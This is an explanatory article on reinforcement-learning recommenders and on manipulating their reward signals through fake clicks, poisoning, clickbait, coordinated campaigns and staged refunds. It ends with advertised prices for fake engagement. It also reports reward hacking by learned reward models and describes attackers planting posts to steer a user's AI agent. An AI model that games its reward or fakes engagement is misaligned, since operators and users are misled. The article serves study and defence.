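# Manipulating recommender systems that learn from clicks, purchases and dwell time

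## How recommenders learn from clicks, purchases and dwell time

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person sees next from a large catalogue, such as the products on a shop's front page, the video that follows the current one, or the next song in a stream. Most users see only a small part of the catalogue and rate almost none of it, so operators rely on records of clicks, purchases and dwell time. Dwell time is how long a user stays with an item (for a video or a track, the time or share played). The operator uses these records to compute a number called the reward signal, and a learning algorithm adjusts the recommendations to increase it.

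This arrangement spares the operator from defining a good recommendation. But because the system learns from the behaviour it records, people who can fake that behaviour can steer the recommendations. How far they can steer them depends on how the system turns behaviour into recommendations, which varies considerably between systems.

### One recommendation, step by step

Suppose Maya opens a camping shop's app. She bought a tent last week and has just looked at sleeping bags. The shop can show her a lantern, a stove or a folding chair. The standard terms for describing what happens next come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards.

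The *state* is all the information the system has about Maya when it chooses an item: the tent, the sleeping bags and her responses to earlier recommendations. The *action* is the item it shows her. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action from the state, usually by giving each item a probability, such as 60% for the lantern, 30% for the stove and 10% for the chair. Maya then skips the item, clicks on it or buys it, and the system logs her response and converts it into a *reward*. The camping shop uses 0 for a skip, 1 for a click and 5 for a purchase. Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2018) chose these values empirically in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Page-wise Recommendations*, a paper from a joint project of Michigan State University and the Chinese online retailer JD.com.

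Finally, the learning algorithm updates the policy, and the system adds the item and Maya's response to her history. Her click therefore serves both as the reward that trains the policy and as part of the state the policy uses to choose the next recommendation.

A system that looks beyond the current item also needs a *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts now. If Maya skips the chair, clicks on the lantern and then buys the stove, the rewards are 0, 1 and 5. With γ = 0.95, the value in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the system credits the first recommendation with

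0 + 0.95 × 1 + 0.95² × 5 ≈ 5.46

With γ = 0, the chair gets no credit. The larger figure may overstate the chair's effect, since Maya might have bought the stove anyway. A learner can estimate that effect only by averaging over many sessions, some with the chair and some without.

### Bandit algorithms

The simplest learners set γ to zero. A bandit algorithm picks one item per round, sees only that item's reward and does not plan beyond that round. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because the algorithm is like a gambler who faces several machines and does not know which pays best. The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the best item.

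Suppose that out of every 100 shoppers who see the lantern, 20 click on it and 2 buy it, for an average reward of 0.30. The stove averages 0.20 and the chair 0.10. The shop does not know these figures and has to estimate them. If it always shows the item with the best average so far, early bad luck can mislead it permanently. About one time in twelve, the first ten shoppers will all skip the lantern. The lantern's average is then zero, and once another item has earned any reward, the shop never shows the lantern again.

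Epsilon-greedy avoids this trap by showing a random item in a fixed share ε of rounds and the item with the best average in the rest. With ε = 0.1 and three items, even the worst item is shown in about 3.3% of rounds. Because the random showings never stop, the shop still loses an average of 0.01 of reward per round long after it has established that the lantern is best, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

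UCB, short for upper confidence bound, directs exploration towards the items about which the shop knows least. In every round it computes an index for each item and shows the item with the highest one:

index = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t counts all rounds so far and n counts the times the shop has shown this particular item. The second term is the exploration bonus. The formula suits rewards between 0 and 1, so the camping shop divides its rewards by five. After 1,000 rounds its figures might look like this:

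| Item | Times shown | Average reward (scaled) | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern | 800 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Stove | 150 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Chair | 50 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

UCB shows the chair next, despite its poor average, because 50 showings leave a lot of room for error in that average. The bonus shrinks with each further showing and roughly halves when the number of showings quadruples. In the long run, UCB's choices depend mainly on the averages, and regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Contextual bandits make the same trade-off but also use the user's state, so tent owners and cyclists can get different items.

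Exploration on a live platform carries a risk that regret does not measure. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) describe a part of YouTube's recommender for which they ruled out epsilon-greedy, because random picks from a catalogue of millions would very likely include inappropriate videos. They instead kept a few of the most probable videos fixed and drew the others at random from the next most probable ones. In a trial, 5% of users received these recommendations and a model learned from their responses. Watch time in that group rose by 0.07%.

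### Q-learning

A bandit gives the folding chair no credit for a stove that Maya buys two steps later. Q-learning can. For each state s and item a it keeps a Q-value, the total (discounted) future reward that the system can expect from showing a in s and acting well afterwards. After every response it moves the Q-value a small step towards a better estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

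Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, α is the step size, and the maximum is taken over every item a′ that the system could show in s′. Suppose the lantern has a Q-value of 0.40. Maya clicks on it, which earns a reward of 1, and the best item in her new state has a Q-value of 0.60. The new target is 1 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 1.57. With α = 0.1, the lantern's Q-value moves a tenth of the way there, to about 0.52. Part of that rise comes from Maya's click and part from the Q-value of the best item in her new state, which is itself based on earlier rewards. Over many updates, a reward in one state therefore affects the estimates for the states that lead to it.

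The method is impractical as a table at the scale of a real shop, because finding the maximum alone requires evaluating every item in the catalogue each time. Zhao and colleagues instead used two neural networks, an "actor" that proposes a page of ten items and a "critic" that estimates the Q-value of that page only. The reward of a page is the sum of the rewards of its items. They used a million shopping sessions from September 2017, then ran a simulation that they call an online test. In simulated sessions of 50 pages, two standard long-term learners earned clearly more than a network that aimed at immediate reward. In sessions of ten pages, the three did about equally well. The result supports aiming at long-term reward to the extent that the simulator resembles real shoppers.

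### REINFORCE and the problem of logged data

Policy-gradient methods change the policy's probabilities directly, without first working out a Q-value for each item. Chen and colleagues brought one of them, REINFORCE, to YouTube. For each recommendation it makes the update

θ ← θ + η · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the parameters of the policy, π(a | s) for the probability it gives item a in state s, R for the discounted reward from that recommendation onwards, and η for the step size. The gradient term is the direction in which the item becomes more probable. A recommendation with a lot of reward after it therefore gets a strong push, and one with no reward after it leaves the policy where it was.

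REINFORCE assumes that the policy being trained chose the logged items itself. On a large platform, most of them were chosen by earlier versions of the policy or by other recommenders running alongside it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, each of ten items earns a reward equal to its number, so item 10 is the best. The old policy showed lower-reward items more often, with item 1 appearing ten times as often as item 10. Without a correction, REINFORCE learns to choose each item with a probability proportional to its reward times its past exposure. It then chooses the best and worst items 4.5% of the time each, and the mediocre items 5 and 6 most often, at 13.6% each.

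The remedy is to multiply each update by an importance weight,

w = π(a | s) / β(a | s)

where β(a | s) is the probability with which the old policy showed the item. If the old policy showed the chair 10% of the time and the new one would show it 30% of the time, every logged showing of the chair counts three times. If the lantern has dropped from 60% to 30%, each of its showings counts half. With this correction the learner in the ten-item example finds item 10. YouTube could not log β for all of its recommenders, so a second output of the same network estimates it from the logs.

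These weights can become very large when β is tiny, and a few lucky records can then have too much influence on the policy. Chen and colleagues capped the weight at e³, about 20. When they raised the cap to e⁵, about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%, which they link to overfitting to a few logged videos that happened to earn high rewards.

YouTube also shows several videos at once. If the system makes K draws from the policy, an item with probability π appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ, and optimizing this probability instead of π multiplies the update by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. For K = 16, the factor is about 13.8 for a video with a probability of 1%, and below 0.1 for one at 30%. Training therefore strongly promotes a promising but rarely shown video and has little effect on one that is already almost certain to appear. The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one item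 on the page.

The gains in live tests were small. The importance weight nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most often nominated videos and raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%, with no significant change in watch time. The correction for showing several videos then added 0.85% to watch time. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that none of these tests isolates the benefit of planning ahead, because the simulations have no changing user state and the live effects come from changes in which videos get exposure. The YouTube work is therefore good evidence that a learner must correct for bias in its logs, but much weaker evidence that it gains from planning ahead within a user's session.

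### Turning behaviour into a reward

All of these methods take the reward as given. Somebody has to decide what a click is worth, and the answers have varied widely.

At YouTube in 2018, the system assigned a reward of zero when a user did not click a recommended video. Other rewards depended on the user's activities, through a formula that Chen and colleagues do not give, and the system summed them over 4 to 10 hours. New events entered training within 24 hours. Rewards can also be tied to a product instead of a user's session. Rawat describes a system on the Chinese marketplace Taobao, tested live in January 2021, whose state was a new product's daily record of exposures, interactions and sales. The system scored each product by its expected value over its early lifetime. Compared with a ranking by predicted clicks, it increased new products' page views by 8.67% and their sales value by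 18.03%.

A music recommender from 2026 has an unusually transparent reward. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, compute it for each track as

r = like + (share of the track played) / 10

where a like counts 1 and its absence 0. The reward runs from 0 to 1.1, and one like is worth as much as ten tracks heard to the end. Listeners liked only 1.13% of the tracks in the data, so for nearly every track the dwell-time term is the whole reward. The learner maximises the sum over a session with γ = 0.9. A session is an unbroken run of recommended tracks; a song that the listener searched for becomes part of the state, but the policy gets no credit for it.

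Matveev and colleagues also use REINFORCE, with one change to the importance weight. A session's reward also depends on later recommendations, which the old policy chose too. They therefore multiply up to ten successive ratios, where the YouTube system used only the first, and cap the product at 0.5. On Yambda-5B, a public dataset of five billion interactions, they estimate a session reward of 0.631, compared with 0.618 for a model that learned only from tracks with a good response and 0.605 for one that predicted the next track. These estimates combine the logs with a second model that predicts likes and listening time. They did not test the model on live listeners.

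### Current industrial systems

The designs from 2018 are now dated. Several large platforms, most visibly in China, run *generative recommenders*, which represent each item as a short string of codes and generate a recommendation one code at a time, much as a language model generates words. Such a model is first trained on logs to reproduce the items that users engaged with, and then trained further with reinforcement learning.

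In the second stage, the model proposes items and lists that the user has never seen, so the logs hold no response to them. Most operators use a learned reward model, a separate model trained on past behaviour, to predict these responses. *OxygenREC-v2* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from JD.com, describes this as the dominant recipe in industrial generative recommendation. The short-video platform Kuaishou used it in its OneRec system, where training against a learned preference score raised watch time on the main app by 0.21% and time in the app by 0.26%, according to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). The e-commerce system in *MARS Technical Report* (2026) combines a reward formula over real user behaviour, which selects training examples, with a learned reward model, which scores lists that users have not seen.

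Many of these systems compare candidates with one another instead of using their scores as they stand. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, set out the calculation behind GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method of this type. For each user the recommender generates a group of candidates, the reward model scores them, and each candidate receives an

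advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 become advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update makes the last candidate more probable and the first less probable. Adding the same amount to all four scores would not change the advantages, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

With a learned reward model, users' clicks and purchases train the reward model, which then trains the recommender. This extra step introduces error because the reward model scores unfamiliar outputs unreliably. The recommender can therefore learn to get high scores without recommending anything better. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without outside manipulation.

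Partly for this reason, Kuaishou and JD.com have gone back to rewarding what users actually did. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes Kuaishou's newer reward, which is based on playing time. Raw playing time favours long videos, so the system compares each viewing with the same user's history of videos of similar length. If Maya plays a 40-second clip for 35 seconds, and that is at least as long as she played 18 out of 20 similar clips, the score is 0.90. Viewings in the top quarter of scores in a training batch get +1, those with an explicit "dislike" get −1, and all others get 0.

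Live tests on Kuaishou's main app, where OneRec by then served 25% of traffic, compared this direct-feedback reward with the learned reward model. Time in the app rose by nearly the same amount with each, 0.299% with direct feedback and 0.269% with the reward model, but user behavior differed much more. Comments rose by 0.9% with direct feedback and 15.5% with the reward model, and forwards by 0.8% and 12.0%. The source of the training data also mattered. In an earlier test, the playing-time reward raised comments by 6.4% when the training data included responses to OneRec's own recommendations, but comments fell by 5.0% when the data came only from the older recommender.

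Tang and colleagues at JD.com rank behaviour by strength of intent, from exposure through click and add-to-cart to order. The simulated shop, with its rewards of 0, 1 and 5, used a similar ranking eight years earlier. The first stage of training gives stronger behaviours more weight and leaves out items that users saw but ignored. In the second stage, a reward between 0 and 1 measures how closely the generated codes match items the user engaged with. In offline tests, the system's first recommendation was an item the user engaged with in 5.64% of cases, against 5.54% for a version that used a ranking model as its reward. The two versions also differed in the first stage, so the comparison cannot show which reward is better. Online, the new first stage raised conversion by 1.6% to 4.4% on the home page and in the feeds, and the new second stage raised sales value by 4.3% on the one surface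 where the engineers tested it.

A reward can influence recommendations even without further training. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) applies it only when the model generates candidates. In experiments on data from Kuaishou's live-streaming service, this also shifted the candidates towards the operator's business goals.

Few of these systems plan ahead as Q-learning does. Matveev and colleagues observe that deployed systems such as OneRec and the first OxygenREC learn to match a ranking model and do not optimise long-term reward. The playing-time rule in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* likewise scores one video at a time. Much of current industry practice is therefore closer to a bandit, even though it is described as reinforcement learning.

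## What counts as manipulating the reward

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) note in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that clicks, purchases and dwell time are common rewards in recommendation, citing the JD.com and YouTube systems described above, and that an adversary can manipulate such feedback to influence the learner. The passage motivates their mathematics and contains no findings about recommenders. Their main experiments use small artificial worlds, such as a chain of states and a ten-by-ten grid. Their one real example is Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release.

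### The argument and its premises

Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. User behaviour determines the reward.
2. An adversary can supply or alter some of that behaviour.
3. The learner cannot tell the false behaviour from the genuine.
4. The adversary can supply enough of it to change the policy.

If all four hold, an adversary can influence what the system recommends. Each of them can fail separately, and for different reasons.

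In the JD.com simulation, user behaviour determined the reward almost directly, with a purchase earning 5. Newer systems put more steps between behaviour and reward. Kuaishou's playing-time rule compares each viewing with the same user's earlier viewings and gives most viewings a reward of 0. A learned reward model generalises from many users' responses, so one false click may slightly shift the predicted reward of many items without changing any of them noticeably. These steps weaken the control that someone making false clicks has over the reward, but they don't remove it, because all of these rewards still derive from behaviour. An operator could measure how much control remains by adding a known number of false responses to a copy of the logs, recomputing the reward and checking how far it moves for the target item.

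The premise that an adversary can "supply or alter" behaviour covers two very different powers. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attacker can supply false behaviour but cannot alter real behaviour. A restaurant owner, for example, can register fake accounts and post invented reviews, but cannot overwrite the ratings of thousands of real customers. Most earlier work on attacking bandits assumed that the attacker could alter real feedback in every round, but only for the item the system had just shown. Fake accounts can send feedback on any item, though whether that feedback counts as reward depends on the platform. In the music recommender of 2026 described above, a song that the listener searched for earns the policy no credit, so false plays that start from a search would not count. To decide whether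 the premise holds for a given platform, an auditor would have to establish who can write to the feedback log, and for which items.

Zeng and colleagues also assume that the learner processes fake records the same way as real ones. Real platforms usually filter traffic first, a step that attack experiments often leave out. *IndirectAD* (2025) presents an attack that increased the exposure of a target item at poisoning ratios as low as 0.05%, on four public datasets and three recommender models, but leaves fraud and bot detection in production to future work. Such a result shows the effect of the false records that get through the filter, but not how many would get through. To estimate that, an operator would have to plant labelled false records in realistic traffic and report both the share that the filter misses and the share of genuine users that it wrongly removes. The first figure means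 little without the second, because a filter could miss no false records simply by removing all traffic.

The last premise concerns how much the attacker changes the reward. Zhang and colleagues themselves prove that no attack succeeds if every change stays below a certain size. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that some learning problems resist attacks that make only a small total change to the rewards, even when the learner has no special defence. The result covers problems in which the reward and the move to the next state are linear functions of a list of features. The paper's test finds the largest margin, ε, by which false rewards can make the attacker's chosen actions the best ones without changing the rewards of those actions. If ε is positive, an attack can succeed with a total change that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.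 Otherwise, the total change has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

An attack can be impossible in this sense. Suppose the camping shop describes its items by features, and the folding chair's features are the exact average of the lantern's and the stove's. A linear reward then always gives the chair the average of the other two rewards. An average cannot exceed both numbers, so no set of false rewards that fits the model can give the chair a higher reward than both other items. A learner that keeps a separate estimate for each item doesn't have this protection.

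Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their criterion on linear approximations of more complex learning environments, and it distinguished easy targets from hard ones. They warn that a result for an approximation may not hold for the original environment. For a recommender, the most direct evidence would be a curve from the operator's own model showing how the target item's exposure rises with the share of false records in the training data.

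### Reward poisoning defined

Reward poisoning means changing the rewards a learner trains on so that it learns a policy the attacker chose. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker replaces the reward r with r + δ, and the learner updates on the sum as if it were the real reward. In Q-learning with step size α, a single false reward shifts the updated Q-value by α × δ. In the earlier example, Maya's click raised the lantern's Q-value from 0.40 to about 0.52. If an attacker erases the click, δ is −1 and the Q-value rises only to about 0.42. One such change rarely matters, but many in the same direction can change which item ranks first.

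A target policy, π†, defines the attacker's goal by listing the items the attacker would accept in each state. In states the attacker doesn't care about, it lists every item. For example, a stove manufacturer might want its stove recommended to everyone who has just bought a tent and not care what other shoppers see. Such a narrow goal affects only a small part of the recommender's policy, so an operator who monitors only overall averages could miss the change.

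The definition contains three conditions:

- The recorded reward differs from the one that the user's own response would have produced, so δ is not zero.
- Someone causes the difference in order to change what the system recommends.
- The change reaches the policy through training.

Fake user injection adds invented interactions and leaves genuine ones untouched. It fits the formula less well because an invented interaction has no genuine r for the attacker to add δ to. Zeng and colleagues solve this by comparing each invented reward with the item's true average. The lantern earns 0.30 per showing on average, so an invented skip deviates by 0.30 and an invented purchase by 4.70.

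### What a threat model has to specify

A claim that an attack works means little without a threat model, which describes what the attacker can see and do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For reward manipulation, it helps to divide capabilities further into access to the feedback, timing and limits on δ, and to state how one counts the attack's cost.

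These choices vary widely even among theoretical papers. For instance, *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir, 2025) studies bandit algorithms that show a ranked list, and a group of users who cannot see anyone else's clicks.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Chattopadhyay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A target policy in as many rounds as possible | One target item in nearly all genuine rounds | A set of target items in nearly all lists |
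| Knowledge | The environment, the learning algorithm and its current Q-values | The learner's running averages and counts | A rough lower bound on the items' appeal, but no other user's clicks |
| Access | Changes the reward of the item shown | Adds records for any item | Determines the clicks on the list shown |
| Timing | Any step | Batches at chosen moments | The opening rounds only |
| Limit on δ | A fixed maximum, Δ | Rewards within the valid range | Click or no click |
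| Cost | Rounds in which the learner does not yet follow the target policy | Number of fake records, and their total deviation | Number of manipulated rounds |

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, as in the model of Zhang and colleagues. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case. A proof that a white-box attack fails is also reassuring about weaker attackers, provided they have no additional access, but a proof that it succeeds may not apply to anyone outside the company.

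An attacker with limited knowledge can still have a lot of control. The group that Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe cannot see other people's behaviour, but it controls every click in the opening rounds. That is plausible on a new service with few users but hard to imagine on a busy one.

The entries for cost also need care. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues add up the changes to the reward:

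C = Σ | r − r̂ |

where r̂ is the reward after the attack. If an attacker turns ten purchases of the lantern into skips, the cost is 50. Ten invented skips cost only 3 by the measure of Zeng and colleagues, though both attacks involve ten records. Zhang and colleagues use the same term, attack cost, for the time the learner takes to obey, so a "cheap" attack in their sense may involve very large changes to the reward. None of these figures is a price. An operator who wants to know whether an attack would pay also needs to know what a false click or purchase costs to obtain.

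### Related forms of manipulation

Much of the older research deals with fake ratings. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes how attacks developed from hand-designed ones to more sophisticated ones. Many of them target recommenders that suggest what people with similar tastes liked. A fake profile has to resemble real users to have much influence there, so its ratings of ordinary items matter as well as its rating of the target item. In a simple bandit, a false click raises the target item's average reward whether or not the account resembles anyone. The difference comes from how the system uses the data, so a platform that selects candidates by similarity and ranks them by expected reward is exposed to both kinds of attack.

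Other attacks alter the input to a fixed policy so that it picks the wrong action, for example by changing a few pixels in a video game. Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion. The policy's choices return to normal once the altered input is gone, whereas a poisoned policy keeps making bad choices until further training corrects it. The distinction is less clear in recommenders, because a user's click is part of the state as well as the source of the reward. If someone else uses Maya's account to click on stoves, she may see more stoves even before the learner trains on those clicks. Other shoppers see more stoves only if that training happens.

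In context poisoning, the attacker changes the information a contextual bandit receives before it chooses an item. Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, model this as a small, bounded change to the features of each item. For example, a shop's recommender might receive data that describes a camper as a cyclist, and so recommend a bicycle pump. The camper's lack of interest is genuine, but the recommender records it as a cyclist's.

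In reward hacking, the learner itself exploits a flawed reward, without any attacker. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a stand-in for the true reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This requirement is so strict that, across all possible policies, including those that choose at random, a pair of reward functions meets it only when one is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more usable standard, which compares the learner with a base policy such as typical human behaviour. The stand-in must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising it yields less true reward than the base policy does.

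*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a service that recommends political content. The service's Q-learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because polarised users responded more reliably to later ones. Every response was the user's own, so δ was zero throughout. Detecting false accounts would not help with this problem, and someone could still fake responses even if the reward were improved.

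### Hard cases

The three conditions give a clear answer when a seller pays for false clicks on a stove and the shop trains its recommender on them. Only some of the conditions hold when the behaviour is real but the motive is not ordinary interest, or when false behaviour affects the policy in another way.

| Case | False reward? | Aimed at the recommendations? | Works through training? |
|---|---|---|---|
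| Clickbait that earns real clicks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fans who agree to play a song | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Bots sent to a rival's stream | Yes | Yes | No, through a penalty |
| Honest purchase, later refunded | Only if the reward stays in place | No | Yes |
| Staged purchase, later refunded | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Personal AI agent that shops for its owner | Disputed | Usually not | Yes |

#### Clickbait

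Suppose the maker of the folding chair gives it a misleading picture, and 30 more of every 100 shoppers click on it, but no additional shoppers buy it. The chair's average reward still rises from 0.10 to 0.40, above the lantern's 0.30. Thirty false clicks would have had the same effect on the policy. But real shoppers made these clicks, and the shop had chosen to count each click as a reward of 1, so the maker has exploited a poor reward without falsifying it.

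*Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (2023) models clickbait by giving each item a click rate, which its supplier can choose strategically, and a fixed value after the click. In simulations, a learner achieved low regret only if its design took the suppliers' incentives into account. The remedy is therefore a better rule for rewarding items, since there are no fake users to detect.

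Creators can also change the content itself. In the commentary *Does YouTube's Algorithm Reward Risky Prank Content?*, Moses (2026), a former member of YouTube's trust and safety team, describes prank creators who escalate from disrupting shops to staging fake thefts and kidnappings to win views. Moses draws on observations from the job and does not measure how strongly the recommender drives this escalation. If Moses is right, it can do more harm than many fake clicks, even though the engagement is genuine.

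#### Fans who coordinate

When users of a platform coordinate the data they control to change what an algorithm learns, researchers call it algorithmic collective action. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tested whether music fans could promote a new song in this way. They took the model that the streaming service Deezer had used to suggest songs for a playlist and trained it on 980,000 playlists from Spotify. Each simulated fan added the song to one playlist and changed nothing else, a restriction that the authors call an authenticity constraint. They measured

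amplification = (rise in the share of other playlists for which the model suggests the song) / (share of playlists that the fans changed)

An amplification of 1 means that the song gets recommendations in proportion to the fans' share of the data. With 0.02% of the playlists, fans who chose the song's position by a common rule reached an average amplification of 22.8, while fans who placed it at random achieved nothing. Groups with as few as 60 playlists reached up to 25, and the song then received about 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that occurs equally often in the data. The absolute gain was modest, since 22.8 times 0.02% is less than half a percent of playlists. Larger groups got more recommendations but less amplification. At 0.2% of the playlists, amplification fell to 10.7 with the common rule and rose to 4.3 with random placement.

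Other listeners and artists lost little. Even for groups with more than 3% of the playlists, the song displaced a relevant one in under 15% of the cases where the model suggested it. The losses were spread across artists of all levels of popularity. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner contrast this with attacks that use fraudulent profiles. They also concede that one person with many playlists, or an artist who is already famous, could use the same method.

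Strictly speaking, this experiment involved no reward, because the model learned which songs follow one another in playlists. But the same question arises in a system that counts plays as reward. When a thousand fans agree to play a song and do so, the plays are choices made by people with real accounts. If that makes the plays real, δ is zero. But the fans would not otherwise have listened so often, and if that makes the extra plays false, δ is the reward from them.

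Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, build the second reading into their model by using one table for what users truly like and another for what their behaviour reveals. They still find that a gap between the two can be beneficial. In their model, a recommender with limited data learns the tastes of the majority but not those of a minority. If part of the majority deliberately engages with a niche item, the system starts to learn the minority's tastes. The extra engagement has to be strong enough to have this effect, but not so strong that the system wrongly classifies the helpers as members of the minority. Under these conditions, recommendations improve for some users and get worse for none, and the platform can benefit too.

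An experiment with data from the book site Goodreads had similar results. Recommendations improved for readers of niche books, and overall accuracy changed very little. The experiment assumed that 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books would take part, far more than most campaigns could hope for. Less ambitious attempts seem to be common. In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

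Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the same algorithm both as an attack and as something ordinary people could do to promote unattractive but socially beneficial content. They prove that it imposes regret on the learner that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Regret measures only lost clicks, so this result doesn't establish which description is right. People who think a recommender should reflect individual taste will see coordinated plays as distortion, while people who think its results are already unfair may see them as a correction.

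#### Bots on a rival's stream

Suppose a musician sends bots to play a competitor's songs, hoping that the platform will detect them and punish the competitor. The plays are false and are meant to change the recommendations, but the immediate δ is positive for the competitor. If the platform doesn't detect the bots, the musician has promoted the competitor instead.

The plan therefore succeeds only if the platform recognises the plays as false and blames the wrong person. Models such as that of Zeng and colleagues, in which the learner accepts every fake record as valid, cannot represent this attack. The attack targets the enforcement system, and training on the false plays does not help it succeed. If the platform only deletes the bot plays, δ returns to zero and the attack fails. The attack works if the platform also demotes the artist or discards genuine plays, so harsher penalties make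 it more attractive.

#### Refunds

A shopper buys the stove, the system records a reward of 5, and two weeks later the shopper returns it. If the shopper was disappointed with the stove, there is no attacker, and failing to remove the reward is a flaw in the shop's accounting. If the manufacturer arranged the purchase and the return, the case meets all three conditions. The two cases can look identical in the log because they differ only in intent. A pattern of returned purchases may be evidence of that intent, but a single return is not.

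By Zeng and colleagues' measure, the staged purchase is a valid record that deviates by 4.80 from the stove's average of 0.20. Because of the refund, it may cost the manufacturer little more than shipping and fees. Cancelling the reward when the stove is returned helps future training but may come too late for the current policy. In 2018, YouTube's system trained on new events within 24 hours, and a shop whose system updated as quickly would have recommended the stove because of the staged purchase for most of the two weeks.

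#### Personal AI agents

Software agents that browse and buy on a person's behalf make it harder to say whose behaviour the reward should reflect. In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, a position paper from the streaming company Spotify, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) treat such agents as legitimate recipients of recommendations. They expect delegation to work best when the person can state a preference in advance, the agent can check the result and a mistake would do little harm. Reordering printer paper meets all three criteria, unlike choosing a gift for a close friend.

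If an agent buys what its owner asked for, the purchase reflects the owner's wishes as well as one made by hand, but the agent's clicks and dwell time do not. An agent might open forty product pages to compare prices and leave each within a second. A shop that rewards clicks would then learn from forty signs of interest that no person felt. No one intended this, so it is not poisoning, but the effect on the training data may be similar. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) warns of such pollution and suggests that platforms detect agents and exclude their data from training. That would also discard purchases that reflect owners' wishes, so the shop would learn less about customers who use agents.

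Detecting an agent does not reveal its purpose either. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue that no single action can show whether an agent acted on its own or followed a hidden instruction, because its owner could always have written an instruction that produces the same action. They studied 370,737 posts from the first 12 days of Moltbook, a social network whose users are all AI agents. Groups of agents did differ measurably. A click model (an assumption about how users read a ranked list and which items they click) predicted upvotes less well when half of its training data came from agents with poor scores for reputation and verification. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks an upvoted post above one without an upvote, fell from 0.640 to 0.586, where 0.5 is chance. These agents were not necessarily malicious, so the result suggests that low-quality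 agents can damage a model without any attack, although a network without human users is a poor guide to a shop where most customers are people.

An agent can also be the victim. *The Like Trap* (2026) describes an attacker who knows the owner's public biography and plants posts that the owner's agent is likely to like. Once the agent likes one, the feed shows it more of them, and eventually even planted posts that have little to do with the owner's interests. The agent chose to like the post, just as the shoppers chose to click on the misleading picture of the chair. Whether its likes are false depends on whether "the user" means the agent, which responded as it normally does, or the owner, who may never have seen the post.

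## Faking engagement on real platforms: prices, cases and effects

Many people who want to fake a reward buy the false behaviour. Sellers advertise views, likes and comments by the thousand, with separate prices for each platform. A false purchase costs far more than a false view because it requires a product, a payment and usually a delivery.

### What a false signal requires

| | Click or view | Dwell time | Purchase |
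|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Not always | Usually, and on some services a paid one | Yes |
| Money | A fraction of a cent | Little on free services, a subscription on others | The cost of the product, plus tax and fees |
| Time | Seconds | As long as the item plays | Days, until delivery |
| Delivery address | No | No | Yes, for physical goods |
| Payment trail on the platform | No | Only for paid accounts | Yes, for every order |

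Platforms can change what an attacker needs to fake some kinds of engagement. A shop that counts only registered customers' clicks requires an account, and a music service that counts only subscribers' plays also requires a subscription and a payment record. Dwell time limits how much each account can fake, however much the attacker spends. An account that plays three-minute songs around the clock finishes 480 a day, so an attacker who wants more plays has to run more accounts.

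For Surfshark's *Fake engagement* (2026), researchers at the company, which sells security software, collected the advertised prices of two websites in August 2026:

| Per 1,000 | Lowest price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Views | $1.40 (TikTok) | $6.70 (YouTube) |
| Likes | about $10 | about $25 |
| Followers | $14 | $78 (YouTube) |
| Shares | $17 (YouTube) | $68 (TikTok) |
| Comments | $93 (YouTube) | $287 (Facebook) |

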